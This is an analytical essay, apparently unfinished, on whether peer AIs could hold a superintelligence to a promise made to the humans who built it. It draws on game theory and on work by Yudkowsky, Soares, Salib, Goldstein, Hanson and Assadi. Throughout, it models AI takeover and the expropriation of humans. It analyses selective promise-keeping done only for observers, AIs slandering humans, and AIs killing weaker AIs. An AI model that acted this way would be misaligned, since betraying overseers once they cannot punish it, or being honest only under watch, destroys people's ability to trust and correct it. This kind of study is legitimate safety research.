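# Other AI systems as an audience for how a superintelligence treats its creators

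## The argument and its five premises

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Nobody has built one, and definitions vary. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses a lower threshold, requiring only that AI agents generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have asked whether humans could make a deal with a superintelligence and trust it to keep its side, given that they couldn't punish it afterwards. One argument for trusting it is that a superintelligence that cheats humans may still have to deal with AIs about as strong as itself, and these may trust it less after seeing it cheat.

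*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, examines this kind of bargain. A laboratory has a young AI that it can still switch off. A reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy the young AI. The laboratory offers to let its AI grow if the AI promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Both sides gain, so they agree. The AI grows, stops the competitor and becomes a superintelligence. It is indifferent to what humans want, and it could now take their share along with everything else.

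When the young AI declared itself bound, the humans could not read its workings well enough to tell whether it would keep its word as a superintelligence. They would have accepted the same promise from an AI that meant to break it. In a shorter piece, *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI with inhuman aims gains nothing by being a dealkeeper, because humans treat betrayers and dealkeepers alike. Once the AI is a superintelligence, the humans have no remedy if it breaks its promise, because the off switch no longer works and no court can enforce the agreement. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should have contract rights because trade would give both sides a reason for peace. But they concede that humans and AIs could not simply contract not to destroy each other, since after a breach nobody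 would be left to sue.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%. Each side secures its share through its power to hurt the other. Humans would lack that power if the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing. The AI would then expect 100% from fighting, and humans could not offer it a better division. Salib and Goldstein accept this point. They intend their scheme for AIs of moderate power, and they write "We are dead either way" about the case in which the first candidates for rights are far stronger than that.

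An AI that valued its word for its own sake would keep the bargain anyway. *Honorable AI*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests that humans look for an AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a poor bet. They argue that humans keep some promises that don't benefit them because a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a habit of keeping only the promises on which their reputation depends. They see no reason to expect training to give an AI the same distaste. The argument from other AIs is therefore about whether self-interest could hold an AI with no sense of honour to its word.

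### What the argument assumes

Self-interest often does this in ordinary trade. In a 2025 interview with Salib for the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, Daniel Filan points out that a lawsuit often costs more than the purchase at stake, but that a buyer can tell everyone if an airline takes his money and provides no flight. The airline then risks losing customers it never cheated, because it has damaged its reputation, which is what others expect of an agent based on its past conduct.

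Game theorists describe the same pressure with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays. When the same players meet again and again, each can answer a betrayal in the next round, and cooperation can pay. In the last round nobody can answer, so betrayal pays again. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a real game can reach its last round without anyone having fixed the number of rounds: it is over when one party gains enough supremacy to betray the other with no realistic chance of retaliation. The superintelligence in the example has reached that point with the humans. It may not have reached it with a peer AI, meaning another AI powerful enough that the superintelligence gains from its cooperation or loses from its hostility. If peers watch what happens to the humans, the old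 promise may still bind. For that to work, five things must be true:

1. Several AIs of comparable power exist.
2. They can see how one of them treated humans, and can attribute the treatment to that same agent.
3. They take it as evidence of how that agent will treat them, or as a precedent, an act that changes what others expect to be permissible from then on, whatever it shows about the actor.
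4. They have no better evidence of how the agent will behave.
5. Losing their trust would cost the superintelligence more than keeping the bargain.

A rough inequality shows how these fit together. Let V be what the superintelligence stands to gain from future dealings with its peers, q the probability that they learn of the breach and blame the right agent, d the fraction of V that it would then lose, and c the value to it of the humans' share. It keeps the bargain if

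q × d × V > c.

With no peers, V is zero. If peers cannot see the breach or cannot tell who committed it, q is zero. If they learn nothing new from it and it sets no precedent, d is zero. Whether the superintelligence should keep its word can depend on d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the humans' share is worth 1 to it, its dealings with peers are worth 100, and q is 0.9. If a breach would lose it 5% of those dealings, the average loss is 4.5, which is more than the share is worth, so it should keep its word. If a breach would lose it only 0.5%, the average loss is 0.45, and it should take the share.

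Whether there will be several comparable AIs is disputed. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a single AI will use a first-mover advantage to dominate all potential competitors, or that several AIs will build one successor to represent their combined goals. Either would be a singleton, a single decision-making agency that no rival could challenge, so it would have no peers to impress.

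It is awkward to attribute the broken promise in this example, even if everything happens in plain view, because the AI that made the promise was much weaker than the one that breaks it. Yudkowsky and Soares would think of the two as different persons. They compare the case to adults who do not feel bound by promises they made at age four, though they warn against pressing the analogy. A peer that took the same view would not think the superintelligence had broken a promise, but it would still have seen the superintelligence rob somebody.

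It is harder to say what the peers would learn from the robbery, and the airline is a poor guide here. The people who hear the passenger's complaint are passengers too, and the airline could do the same to them. A peer AI, unlike the humans, can hit back, so it may conclude only that the superintelligence robs those who cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly this pattern. They think the realistic young AI keeps its deals with parties who can tell dealkeepers from dealbreakers, and that humans are not among them. The robbery could still set a precedent without the peers judging the superintelligence's character. They need only think that robbing a weaker party has become acceptable, and that any of them could be the weaker party one day.

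The requirement that peers have no better evidence matters to only part of the argument. If superintelligences can inspect each other's code or minds, they have less reason to study how one of them treated humans. But an act can set a precedent even among agents who already know each other's characters perfectly.

As for how much lost trust matters, Salib doubts that reputation alone can support a complex economy. He told Filan that reputation builds on law, and that people who do manage without law tend to live in tight communities where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and on a small scale. Filan put the reliability of his own informal arrangements at "a solid 80%". A handful of superintelligences in constant contact might resemble such a community in its numbers and repeated dealings, which would make V large. But the stakes would not be small, and c depends on what the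 humans bargained for. A significant fraction of the universe is a great deal to give up for a good reputation, though a single planet might not be.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), expects that humans could retire in comfort among vastly more capable robots, provided the robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), expects AIs to have reason to leave human property alone because each would fear being the next target. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that superintelligences could honor commitments to each other, by reading each other's minds, but would not honor commitments to humans. Hanson relies on shared law and Assadi chiefly on precedent, so neither depends much on the idea that cheating humans reveals a bad character.

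### Judges, enforcers and competitors

In the argument so far, peer AIs act as judges of conduct. They watch how the superintelligence treats humans and adjust their own dealings with it in response. They might demand more security before a joint project, or avoid the superintelligence. They don't have to care about humans or help them.

An enforcer would also step in on the humans' behalf, accepting a quarrel with an equal to protect a third party. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a hope of this sort, that a variety of AIs would replicate the checks and balances of the US constitution. It also describes Yudkowsky's worry that such AIs would cooperate well enough to function as one. They might then check each other and still treat humans the way an unchecked government treats people it has little need of. Bayesian Investor expects something between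 the two and cannot tell which is closer. Judges could exist even under such a government, because an AI that would never fight for humans may still take note of who cheated them.

Other AIs could also compete to do business with humans, and this is the only role for which there is a worked-out model. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first circulated in November 2025), the economist Henry Thompson imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. Several equally strong superintelligences each control an area. No human government can punish any of them, but humans can move some of their zinc production from one area to another. In every period, the local superintelligence can trade for zinc, steal it, or skim, which means taking little enough that the humans have no reason to leave. If it ever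 steals, the humans leave for good.

Write S for what the superintelligence gets in the period when it steals, T for what it gets by skimming, s for what it can still get in each period after the humans have left, and E for its gain from honest trade. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the superintelligence values the next period relative to the present one. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S at once and s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The superintelligence skims if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which reduces to

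δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the future income the superintelligence loses when the humans flee, discounted by one period, and the right side is the extra it gains by stealing today. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, it skims once δ reaches 0.5. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which superintelligences compete for humans by offering to take less from them.

A superintelligence in this market never trades honestly, because Thompson ranks the gain from trade below the gain from every kind of taking, even the little that can be taken after the humans have left. The humans therefore lose something in every period, and the best they can hope for is a superintelligence that takes in moderation. Even then it has broken its word, and its rivals profit when the humans leave, whether or not those rivals think any less of it.

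The market also works only while humans produce something that AIs want and can take the means of producing it with them. The humans' share in the initial bargain may consist of land, energy or stars, which stay behind when their owners flee. Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade has a similar limit. AIs may buy resources from humans, but after that only the value of human labour keeps the exchange going. If AIs are short of energy, they do better to seize the power supply than to spend any of it on keeping workers alive. A judge's distrust does not depend on whether humans are useful, so the argument from reputation would cover cases that the market cannot.

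Competition also fails if the superintelligences collude or if one far outgrows the others. Thompson thinks humans would then face a monopolist, and that a patient one would still leave them enough to keep producing, so that it could take from them again the next year.

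## What breaking a promise to humans would tell another AI

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a "Foole" who reasons as the superintelligence does. The Foole thinks it reasonable to keep a promise when that benefits him and to break it when it doesn't. He is surest of this when the prize would let him ignore "not only the dispraise, and revilings, but also the power of other men". Hobbes is interested in cases where the other side has already done its part, as the humans who bargained with the young AI did by letting it grow.

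Hobbes replies that where there is no government, nobody is strong enough to defend himself alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others would accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably count on that mistake. Even if they do accept him, Hobbes thinks breaking the covenant was unreasonable. A superintelligence without peers would need no allies and could ignore this argument, but one with peers might have to take it seriously.

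Many readers find Hobbes's reply to the Fool too quick. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Robson (2015) considers the most compelling objection to be the philosopher Gregory Kavka's, that breaking a covenant is reasonable if the gain is large enough and the chance of discovery and punishment small enough. Robson distinguishes between overt and covert Fools. An overt Fool, who announces that he will break his word when it suits him, is obviously imprudent. A covert Fool breaks his word secretly, and Robson argues that he will feel guilty at first and, once the guilt fades, will cheat so often that somebody is likely to catch him. That may be a good argument about people, but there is little reason to expect a superintelligence with no sense of honour to feel guilt. The chance that its peers will find out could still restrain it.

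Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, works out how large that chance has to be. His players meet in pairs, and each can keep a covenant, double-cross the other player or refuse to deal. If both keep the covenant, each gets 1. A double-crosser gets 1 + g from a partner who keeps it, and a refusal gives both players 0. Everyone deals with the innocent and refuses the guilty for ever, and a double-cross becomes public with probability q. If each player has a partner in every round, Vanderschraaf's condition for honesty reduces to

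δ ≥ g/(g + q),

where δ again measures how much a player values the next round relative to the present one. With g = 1, δ must be at least 0.5 if every double-cross becomes public, and about 0.91 if one in ten does. If none does, no amount of patience is enough.

Gossip may be a poor substitute for public knowledge. Vanderschraaf ran simulations in which players could share lists of cheats only in private. Half the players were honest and half were Fooles. When the Fooles double-crossed every partner who hadn't cheated them first, the honest players did far better. But when the Fooles cheated only a third of the time and added their victims to the lists they passed on, the Fooles did better over 500 rounds. When three quarters of the players were honest, the honest ones eventually overtook them. A superintelligence could try the same slander by telling its peers that the humans broke the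 bargain first.

### The farmer and the hen

Even if every peer sees the breach and nobody disputes the facts, Hobbes's reply works only if the allies infer that a man who deceived somebody else would deceive them. That inference is easy when the victim was also an ally. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it carries over to an AI that wrongs humans. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they consider whether an AI would refuse to work with another after seeing it steal from humans. They think this is about as likely as people concluding that a man is a thief because he took eggs from a hen in his barn. They write that an AI could violate human property rights and respect those of AIs "without any tension or contradiction".

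The comparison leaves out the promise. Nobody has promised the hen anything, and she can't make an agreement. Humans can, and in the example they gave up their off switch in exchange for a promise. When Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how people should behave, they hold that any things that can talk to each other should deal fairly, and they object to users who promise ChatGPT money it will never receive. But they don't expect a superintelligence to share this view, and the argument from reputation can't assume that it would.

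The farmer's neighbours think nothing of the eggs because they know that honest people take eggs as readily as thieves do, so they learn almost nothing about a man's honesty from seeing him do it. Whether another AI would learn as little from a broken promise to humans depends on what kinds of AI would break one.

### Three types of AI

A universal keeper keeps its agreements with everyone, including those who cannot punish it. A selective keeper keeps them only with those who can verify its intentions or punish it. A breaker breaks any agreement when it gains by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the selective keeper to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats customers who look gullible. Hobbes thought selective keepers, such as people who keep faith with everyone except heretics, were unreasonable. He argued that if the other party's fault is enough to release someone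 from a promise, it should have been enough to stop him making it. That argument has no force against a selective keeper that never meant to be bound by its promise.

A peer that expects to stay about as strong as another AI cares only whether that AI is a breaker, because universal and selective keepers would both keep an agreement with the peer. A peer afraid of falling behind would also care which kind of keeper the AI is, but that fear belongs with the argument from precedent. The peer's trust in the AI is the probability that the AI is either kind of keeper.

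Suppose that 20% of superintelligences are universal keepers, 70% are selective keepers and 10% are breakers. A peer that knows nothing else about an AI trusts it at 0.90. Suppose also that the AIs give no thought to who is watching, so that selective keepers and breakers both break their promises to humans. The peer now sees a breach. Eight AIs in ten would have committed it, and seven of those eight are selective keepers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, trust becomes

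0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

The robbery has barely lowered the peer's trust in the superintelligence. If the shares are instead 20% universal keepers, 20% selective keepers and 60% breakers, trust starts at 0.40 and a breach lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The odds that the superintelligence is trustworthy halve, from 2:3 to 1:3.

If u, s and b are the shares of universal keepers, selective keepers and breakers, the odds that the AI is trustworthy are u + s to b before the breach and s to b after it. A breach therefore multiplies the odds by s/(u + s). This factor doesn't depend on the share of breakers, only on how the trustworthy AIs divide into selective and universal keepers. Hobbes's reply to the Foole fits the case where s is zero, so a single breach destroys trust completely.

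| Universal, selective, breaker | Trust before | After a kept promise | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |

Nobody knows the real shares, since no superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares think the selective keeper is the realistic type, and if they are right, the top row is closest to the real shares. Another AI may also judge by its own case. If it has robbed its own humans but deals honestly with other AIs, it is a selective keeper itself and will hardly be shocked by another. The third row would fit better if developers managed to train a general habit of honesty that survived into superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker AIs might have such a habit but expect it to fail later. In that world a breach would badly damage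 an AI's reputation, but four AIs in five would keep their promises without caring about reputation, so humans would need the reputation argument least there.

A fall in trust also matters only if it changes what peers do. A peer that must be 80% sure of a partner before starting a joint project will accept an AI at 87.5% as readily as one at 90%. It would have rejected an AI at 40% however that AI treated humans.

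### Keeping a promise for an audience

These figures are for AIs that act as though nobody is watching. An AI that knows its peers are watching may keep a promise it would otherwise break. Let c be what the AI loses by keeping the promise, and let V now be the value of full trust from its peers, so that trust of 0.90 is worth 0.90V. Assume for now that V is the same for every type and that peers are sure to see what happens.

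If every type keeps the promise, keeping it tells the peers nothing, and trust stays at 0.90 in the population with 70% selective keepers. Let t be the trust that would be left after a breach. A selective keeper or a breaker then does better to keep the promise if

c < (0.90 − t)V.

The conclusion now depends on t, and Bayes' rule can't supply its value. Rasmusen (2005) explains why in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*. When all types act alike, which economists call a pooling equilibrium, any other act has probability zero. Bayes' rule would have to divide by that zero to work out what an unexpected act means, so the modeller must instead choose what observers would believe. Rasmusen goes through several ways of choosing.

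Peers could leave their beliefs unchanged after a breach, treating it as a mistake any type might make. Trust then stays at 0.90, so neither selective keepers nor breakers have a reason to keep the promise. Another approach, the intuitive criterion, rules out any type that could not have gained from the breach, whatever peers concluded from it. That excludes universal keepers, who would not break a promise for any gain in trust. If peers think selective keepers and breakers are equally likely to break the promise, they will mostly attribute a breach to selective keepers, who are seven times as common as breakers. Trust after a breach, t, is then 0.875, and all three types keep the promise only if it costs less than 0.025V. Peers could also conclude that any AI that breaks the promise is a breaker. Then t is 0, and every type keeps any promise that costs less than 0.9V.

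To keep a promise, an AI would give up as much as 36 times more under the harsh reading than under the lenient one. In the earlier example, dealings with peers were worth 100 (V = 100) and the humans' share was worth 1. The superintelligence would keep that promise either way, because by breaking it, it would lose 2.5 under the lenient reading and 90 under the harsh one. If the humans' share were worth 10, it would keep the promise only if its peers read a breach harshly.

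The harsh reading has some merit when the AI gains little by breaking its promise. Rasmusen describes a university that would reject anyone who applied to its economics PhD, and considers the view that a person foolish enough to apply anyway can't have the good taste to love economics. Other AIs might reason similarly about an AI that openly robs humans of something trivial. They might infer that it cares very little about trust, which fits a breaker better than a selective keeper. The inference weakens as the stakes grow, because a selective keeper might also give up some trust for a galaxy.

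Peers' expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the humans' share is worth 20 and V is still 100. If peers expect both selective keepers and breakers to rob humans, they take a kept promise as the sign of a universal keeper, and their trust rises to 1.00. A breach leaves it at 0.875. Keeping the promise is then worth only 12.5, so selective keepers and breakers rob the humans. If peers instead expect every AI to keep such promises and take a breach as the sign of a breaker, an AI that robs the humans loses 90, so none do. AIs with the same aims could settle into either pattern. Vanderschraaf found something similar among his players. Even when everybody knows who has cheated, some stable patterns of play let some players exploit others now and then, because the victims would lose more by starting a boycott. He concludes that rationality alone does not explain why people cooperate.

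So the hen comparison may describe a custom that AIs might or might not have. In a village where everybody believed that eggs belonged to the hens, taking one would be theft and would ruin a farmer's reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that AIs have no reason to adopt such a custom and a strong reason not to, since each of them would gain by robbing its own humans. That seems right about adopting the custom, but it doesn't show that AIs would abandon it if they already had it.

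### Cheap promises and good deeds done to be seen

Almost any AI would keep an easy promise while its peers are watching, so a peer learns little from seeing one kept. If a superintelligence promises to leave humans a planet, they have the planet whether it keeps the promise out of honour or to impress its peers. But it has to keep that promise every day, and if its peers disappear or stop caring, a superintelligence that kept it only to impress them no longer has a reason to keep it. The humans would have no warning of this, even after ten thousand years of good conduct.

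*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models this kind of imitation. A chain store faces a series of rivals, each of which decides whether to enter one of its markets. If a rival stays out, the chain gets more than 1. If a rival enters, the chain gets 0 by giving in and loses 1 by starting a price war. An ordinary chain would give in to the last rival, since it has no later rivals to deter. The next-to-last rival can foresee this, and the game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that, by the same reasoning, the chain would give in to every rival. Kreps and Wilson then added a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it likes price wars.

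In their example, that chance is one in ten, and a rival gains as much from an uncontested entry as it loses in a price war. A weak chain would then be certain to fight any entry while five or more rivals remained, and no rival would enter until three were left. For most of the game, nobody can tell a weak chain from a strong one. The strong chain corresponds to a universal keeper, which keeps promises for their own sake and not for show.

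The weak chain's incentive to fight depends on how its rivals would interpret a surrender. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals would take it as proof of weakness and never change their minds. They call this assumption "somewhat arbitrary", but not every assumption would work. In their example, a surrender has to lower the estimated chance that the chain is strong from 1/10 to below 1/16, or a weak chain would rather give in. The rivals also have more reason to interpret a surrender harshly than peer AIs would, because each rival is in the same position as the one before, and a chain that gave in to one will probably give in to the next. A peer AI is not in the position that the humans were in, and may have no reason to expect the same treatment.

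Behavior that is being watched can still carry information if it is harder for some types of agent than for others. The economist Michael Spence made this point about education in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, more able people can get more schooling than the others would think worth matching. Employers can then learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it.

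Keeping a promise to humans is a poor signal by this standard, because a selective keeper and a breaker would give up the same resources to do it. Only a universal keeper would sacrifice less overall, because it also cares about keeping its word. The sacrifice can therefore separate universal keepers from everyone else, but not selective keepers from breakers, and breakers are the ones a peer is worried about.

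However, trust may be worth more to one type than to another. A selective keeper expects to deal honestly with its peers for a very long time, while a breaker may plan to cheat one of them soon, after which the rest will shun it. Suppose that full trust is worth 100 to selective keepers and 10 to breakers, and that the humans' share is worth 20. If peers expect only breakers to rob humans, they will be right, because a selective keeper will give up 20 to protect 100, but a breaker won't give up 20 to protect 10. A breach would then identify a breaker. But breakers could easily be the ones who value trust more. A breaker that plans one enormous fraud may value trust more than any other AI does, because its victim has to trust it first, and it would then keep its promises to humans carefully.

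By rewarding good treatment of humans, peers would also make it weaker evidence. In 2006 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled good deeds that people do partly to be seen. Onlookers can't easily tell a generous person from one who wants a reward or wants to look generous, so paying for good deeds or publicising them can make each one a weaker sign of generosity. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) raises the same worry about AI companies, since a company that knows which signals earn approval may send them without the conduct they are meant to show. She adds that some signals require little change in behaviour, while more demanding ones may keep a company from competing successfully. An AI among rivals has this problem too, because giving humans a large part of its resources would be convincing but would leave it weaker than peers that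 had kept everything.

### Conduct toward the powerless

A defender of the argument could reply that an AI's treatment of humans should be the best evidence of its character, because nothing compels it to treat them well. Good behaviour toward a peer that can retaliate shows nothing, because every type of AI behaves well toward such a peer. Hobbes would agree with part of this. He says that an unrighteous man does not become righteous by what he does from fear, because he is still following his own advantage.

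The table supports the defender on kept promises. When the AIs give no thought to an audience, one kept promise raises trust to 1.00, even in the population where most AIs are breakers. The table supports the defender much less on broken promises, since a breach hardly matters where selective keepers are common. Kept promises are also good evidence only while the AI doesn't know that anyone is collecting it. Once it knows, it has a reason to behave well, and its conduct is no longer free of compulsion.

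A superintelligence would seldom be sure that a broken promise would never be discovered. Let V be 100 again, and suppose that peers would read a breach as the mark of a breaker. If keeping the promise means giving up 1, even a breaker would keep it at a 2% chance of discovery, because the expected loss from a breach is 1.8. If keeping it means giving up 50, the chance has to be above 55%. Peers who discover an old act of honesty toward humans should therefore ask how much the AI gave up. If it gave up little, the act is weak evidence that the AI isn't a breaker, however private the act seemed at the time. Peers that could inspect the AI's code might not need to work this out.

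Yudkowsky and Soares mention that human laws protect some animals, including pets, according to human values and tastes. But a person's kindness to a pet doesn't show that he will repay a loan. Similarly, a superintelligence might honour its bargain with humans because it happened to like them, and still cheat any peer it could. The three types leave out an AI like that, and if such AIs are common, trust of 1.00 after a kept promise is too high.

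Cruelty may be more telling than kindness. Many people would hesitate to lend money to a man who kicks his dog, and experiments on how people judge those who mistreat third parties are evidence about whether people infer untrustworthiness from cruelty. A peer AI would want to know whether that inference is accurate, such as how often people who kick their dogs fail to repay loans.

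## Why AIs might protect humans to protect themselves

The argument from precedent relies on AIs that might one day be weak themselves and so have a reason to stop a superintelligence from robbing humans. The argument doesn't depend on how many of them are selective keepers and how many are breakers.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) applies the idea to uploads, computer copies of human brains that Hanson thought might arrive before anybody could design a human-level AI. He considered what would happen if uploads tried to take over by force, and compared this to a revolt in which short people kill all the tall people tonight. Short people could plausibly win if they organised, but they know that "all the blond people might go next week", and some of their best friends are tall. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations. He therefore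 wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and trade through the same institutions, and in a footnote he extended this advice to AIs.

In 2009 Hanson argued that humans and robots should share one law, and his readers kept asking why the robots wouldn't exterminate everybody. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he replied that everyone else could agree to exterminate retirees today, and nobody does. Organising the killing would be hard, so it would be worthwhile only if the victims owned enough. Having done it once, the killers could do it again more easily, so each of them would have more reason to fear becoming a victim later. Victims with many ties to the rest of society are even harder to organise against, because they hear of the plan early and can suggest another target. Hanson saw no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people to exterminate everyone over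 100, provided the robots gain power gradually and respect the law at each step.

A law against attacking weaker agents could hold if no agent is stronger than all the others together. The agents can agree to side with whoever is attacked, so that a strong agent that attacks a weak one faces a stronger group. Conspirators who want to rob a minority must then win over most of the others before anybody reports them, and everyone they approach takes a risk by listening. If they succeed, they belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities, and the next plot is easier to organise. This protection doesn't depend on human kindness, but it is weaker when the victims differ sharply from everyone else. If the difference is obvious, a plotter can expect his own side to join him without asking, and the others can treat the robbery as a special case that won't happen again.

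In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson later narrowed his proposal to contracts for retirement and inheritance. He thought that if courts enforced these contracts for everyone, later generations would hesitate to break the ones they had with humans, for fear that other contracts would break down too. He accepted that this might fail in some scenarios.

### Assadi's case

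Guive Assadi uses the same fear to argue that AIs should be able to own property and earn wages. He calls the security of property a focal point in a coordination game, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. Theft is a bad idea if everybody expects everybody else to defend owners, because a thief is then on his own. If everybody expects looting, it makes sense to loot early. People can follow either pattern without liking property. Assadi thinks property is not an instinct, since hunter-gatherers oblige a good hunter to hand over his kill, and ridicule, shun and occasionally murder those who won't. An AI without human instincts could therefore have the same reasons to respect property that people have.

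Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason to leave them alone is that taking everything they own would destroy everybody's trust in property. People would worry that they were next. Even those who felt safe would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

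The Bolsheviks tried something close to this between 1918 and 1921, under War Communism. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and eliminated private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of *AXRP*, Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also in a civil war, so the policy wasn't the only cause. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories. An economy that collapses after that could still survive the robbery of people who produce nothing.

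Assadi claims that the argument holds even if humans only live off their investments, because taking those investments would weaken property rights and so threaten the AIs. He expects an AI that considers robbing humans to think, "first they came for the humans, and I did not speak out". He is adapting lines by Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish descent, some of them in his own congregation. He had wrongly assumed that the persecution would stop at a certain line.

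Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to be able to own property and make contracts, but they rely on trade between humans and AIs. In their model, attacking a peaceful opponent gives the attacker 5,000 once and ends the game, while an honest trade gives each side 3 and leaves both free to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. They ignore discounting, which they say would in general only raise the number of trades needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades would match the gain from attacking. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, and this reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If AIs and humans trade many times a day, δ could be that high.

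Salib and Goldstein's argument works only if humans still have something to sell. They argue that humans could for a long time, because even AIs that are better at every task might pay humans to do the less valuable ones, to save their own time. Assadi's argument doesn't require this, but it does require several AIs. Salib and Goldstein's model treats AIs as a single player, so it includes no other AIs for which a precedent could be set.

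A footnote by Salib and Goldstein contains a good example of how robbing one group can harm bystanders. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, because a lender couldn't recover his money once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The foreigners lost money without being accused of anything. An AI that had lent money to humans, or owned a company jointly with them, would have a similar reason to object to the seizure of those humans' assets, because its own investment would be at risk whatever it expected to happen next.

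### Who would be next

Filan doubted that AIs would see humans as Americans see Alaskans. Property is useful because it lets productive people plan and invest, and by 2100 humans may not produce anything. Superintelligences and humans are also in very different positions, unlike ordinary Americans and Alaskans.

Assadi asked Filan to imagine several grades of AI, from A AIs, which are slightly more capable than humans, through B AIs to C AIs, the most capable. If the stronger grades expropriate humans, the A AIs will realise that they are now at the bottom. Filan replied that the stronger AIs could expropriate only those who do no useful work. That would include the humans but not the A AIs, which still do some.

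Assadi answered that the A AIs won't be useful forever. As newer AIs replace them, they will end up with savings and no work, as the humans did, and by then they will have helped establish that "the useless ones can be liquidated". Every grade of AI that expects a better one to follow has the same worry. He suggested that some AIs might also want to retire, but he didn't want to rest the argument on that.

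The question is then whether AIs will keep becoming obsolete. Filan thought that AI design might eventually reach a limit, or that old AIs might receive upgrades indefinitely. Assadi asked why humans couldn't receive upgrades as well. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since their designers could plan for it and evolution did not. Assadi suggested that even if design reached a limit, fashions would still change, and the AIs best at making one children's fad might not be best at making the next. He called this very speculative, and it is a weak reason for an AI to leave a trillion dollars alone, much weaker than expecting to be replaced within a few years.

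The A AIs would also need some way to act on their fear. They will have no power to resist once they are obsolete, so they would have to defend the humans while others still need their work. Assadi suggested a general strike. Filan gave an example in which top AIs make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs 40% and humans none. The top AIs could survive a strike, but Assadi thought the cost of labour would rise enough to make robbing the humans a bad deal. Filan pointed out that the top AIs might kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first. He added that simple, repetitive jobs might always suit small, cheap AIs, in which case the top AIs would have to replace the ones they killed. Neither claimed to know how easy computers would be to destroy.

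The AIs with the best reason to protect humans would therefore tend to have the least power to do it. At least until somebody builds D AIs, the C AIs have the most power and the least to fear.

A rough sum shows how much fear would be enough. Suppose that equally strong AIs together own property worth W, that humans own property worth H, and that the AIs could seize it all at a cost of K and share it evenly. Let f be the fraction of its own property that each AI then expects to lose, on balance, through later seizures and the damage to trade. The seizure pays if

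H − K > fW.

K in this formula captures Hanson's point that the victims must be worth eating. If humans own nine times as much as the AIs and K is small, the AIs gain by taking human property even if they expect to lose all their own property. If humans own 1% of all property, the AIs are deterred once they expect to lose slightly more than 1% of theirs.

An AI's f depends on its expected gains as well as its expected losses, because whatever one AI loses in a later round, others gain. An AI that expects to be a robber as often as a victim loses only what the robberies destroy or prevent others from producing. An A AI expects to be mostly a victim, so its f is high. A C AI may expect to profit from several rounds before it becomes a victim, so its f could be close to zero or negative.

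Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property even if they never rob humans, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest them. If so, AIs will have less to gain from robbing humans as time passes. Trade might protect humans early on, while they own nearly everything and AIs still need their work, and precedent might protect them later, when they own little. The dangerous period would be in between, if human work became worthless while humans still owned most of the world.

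### The mouse city

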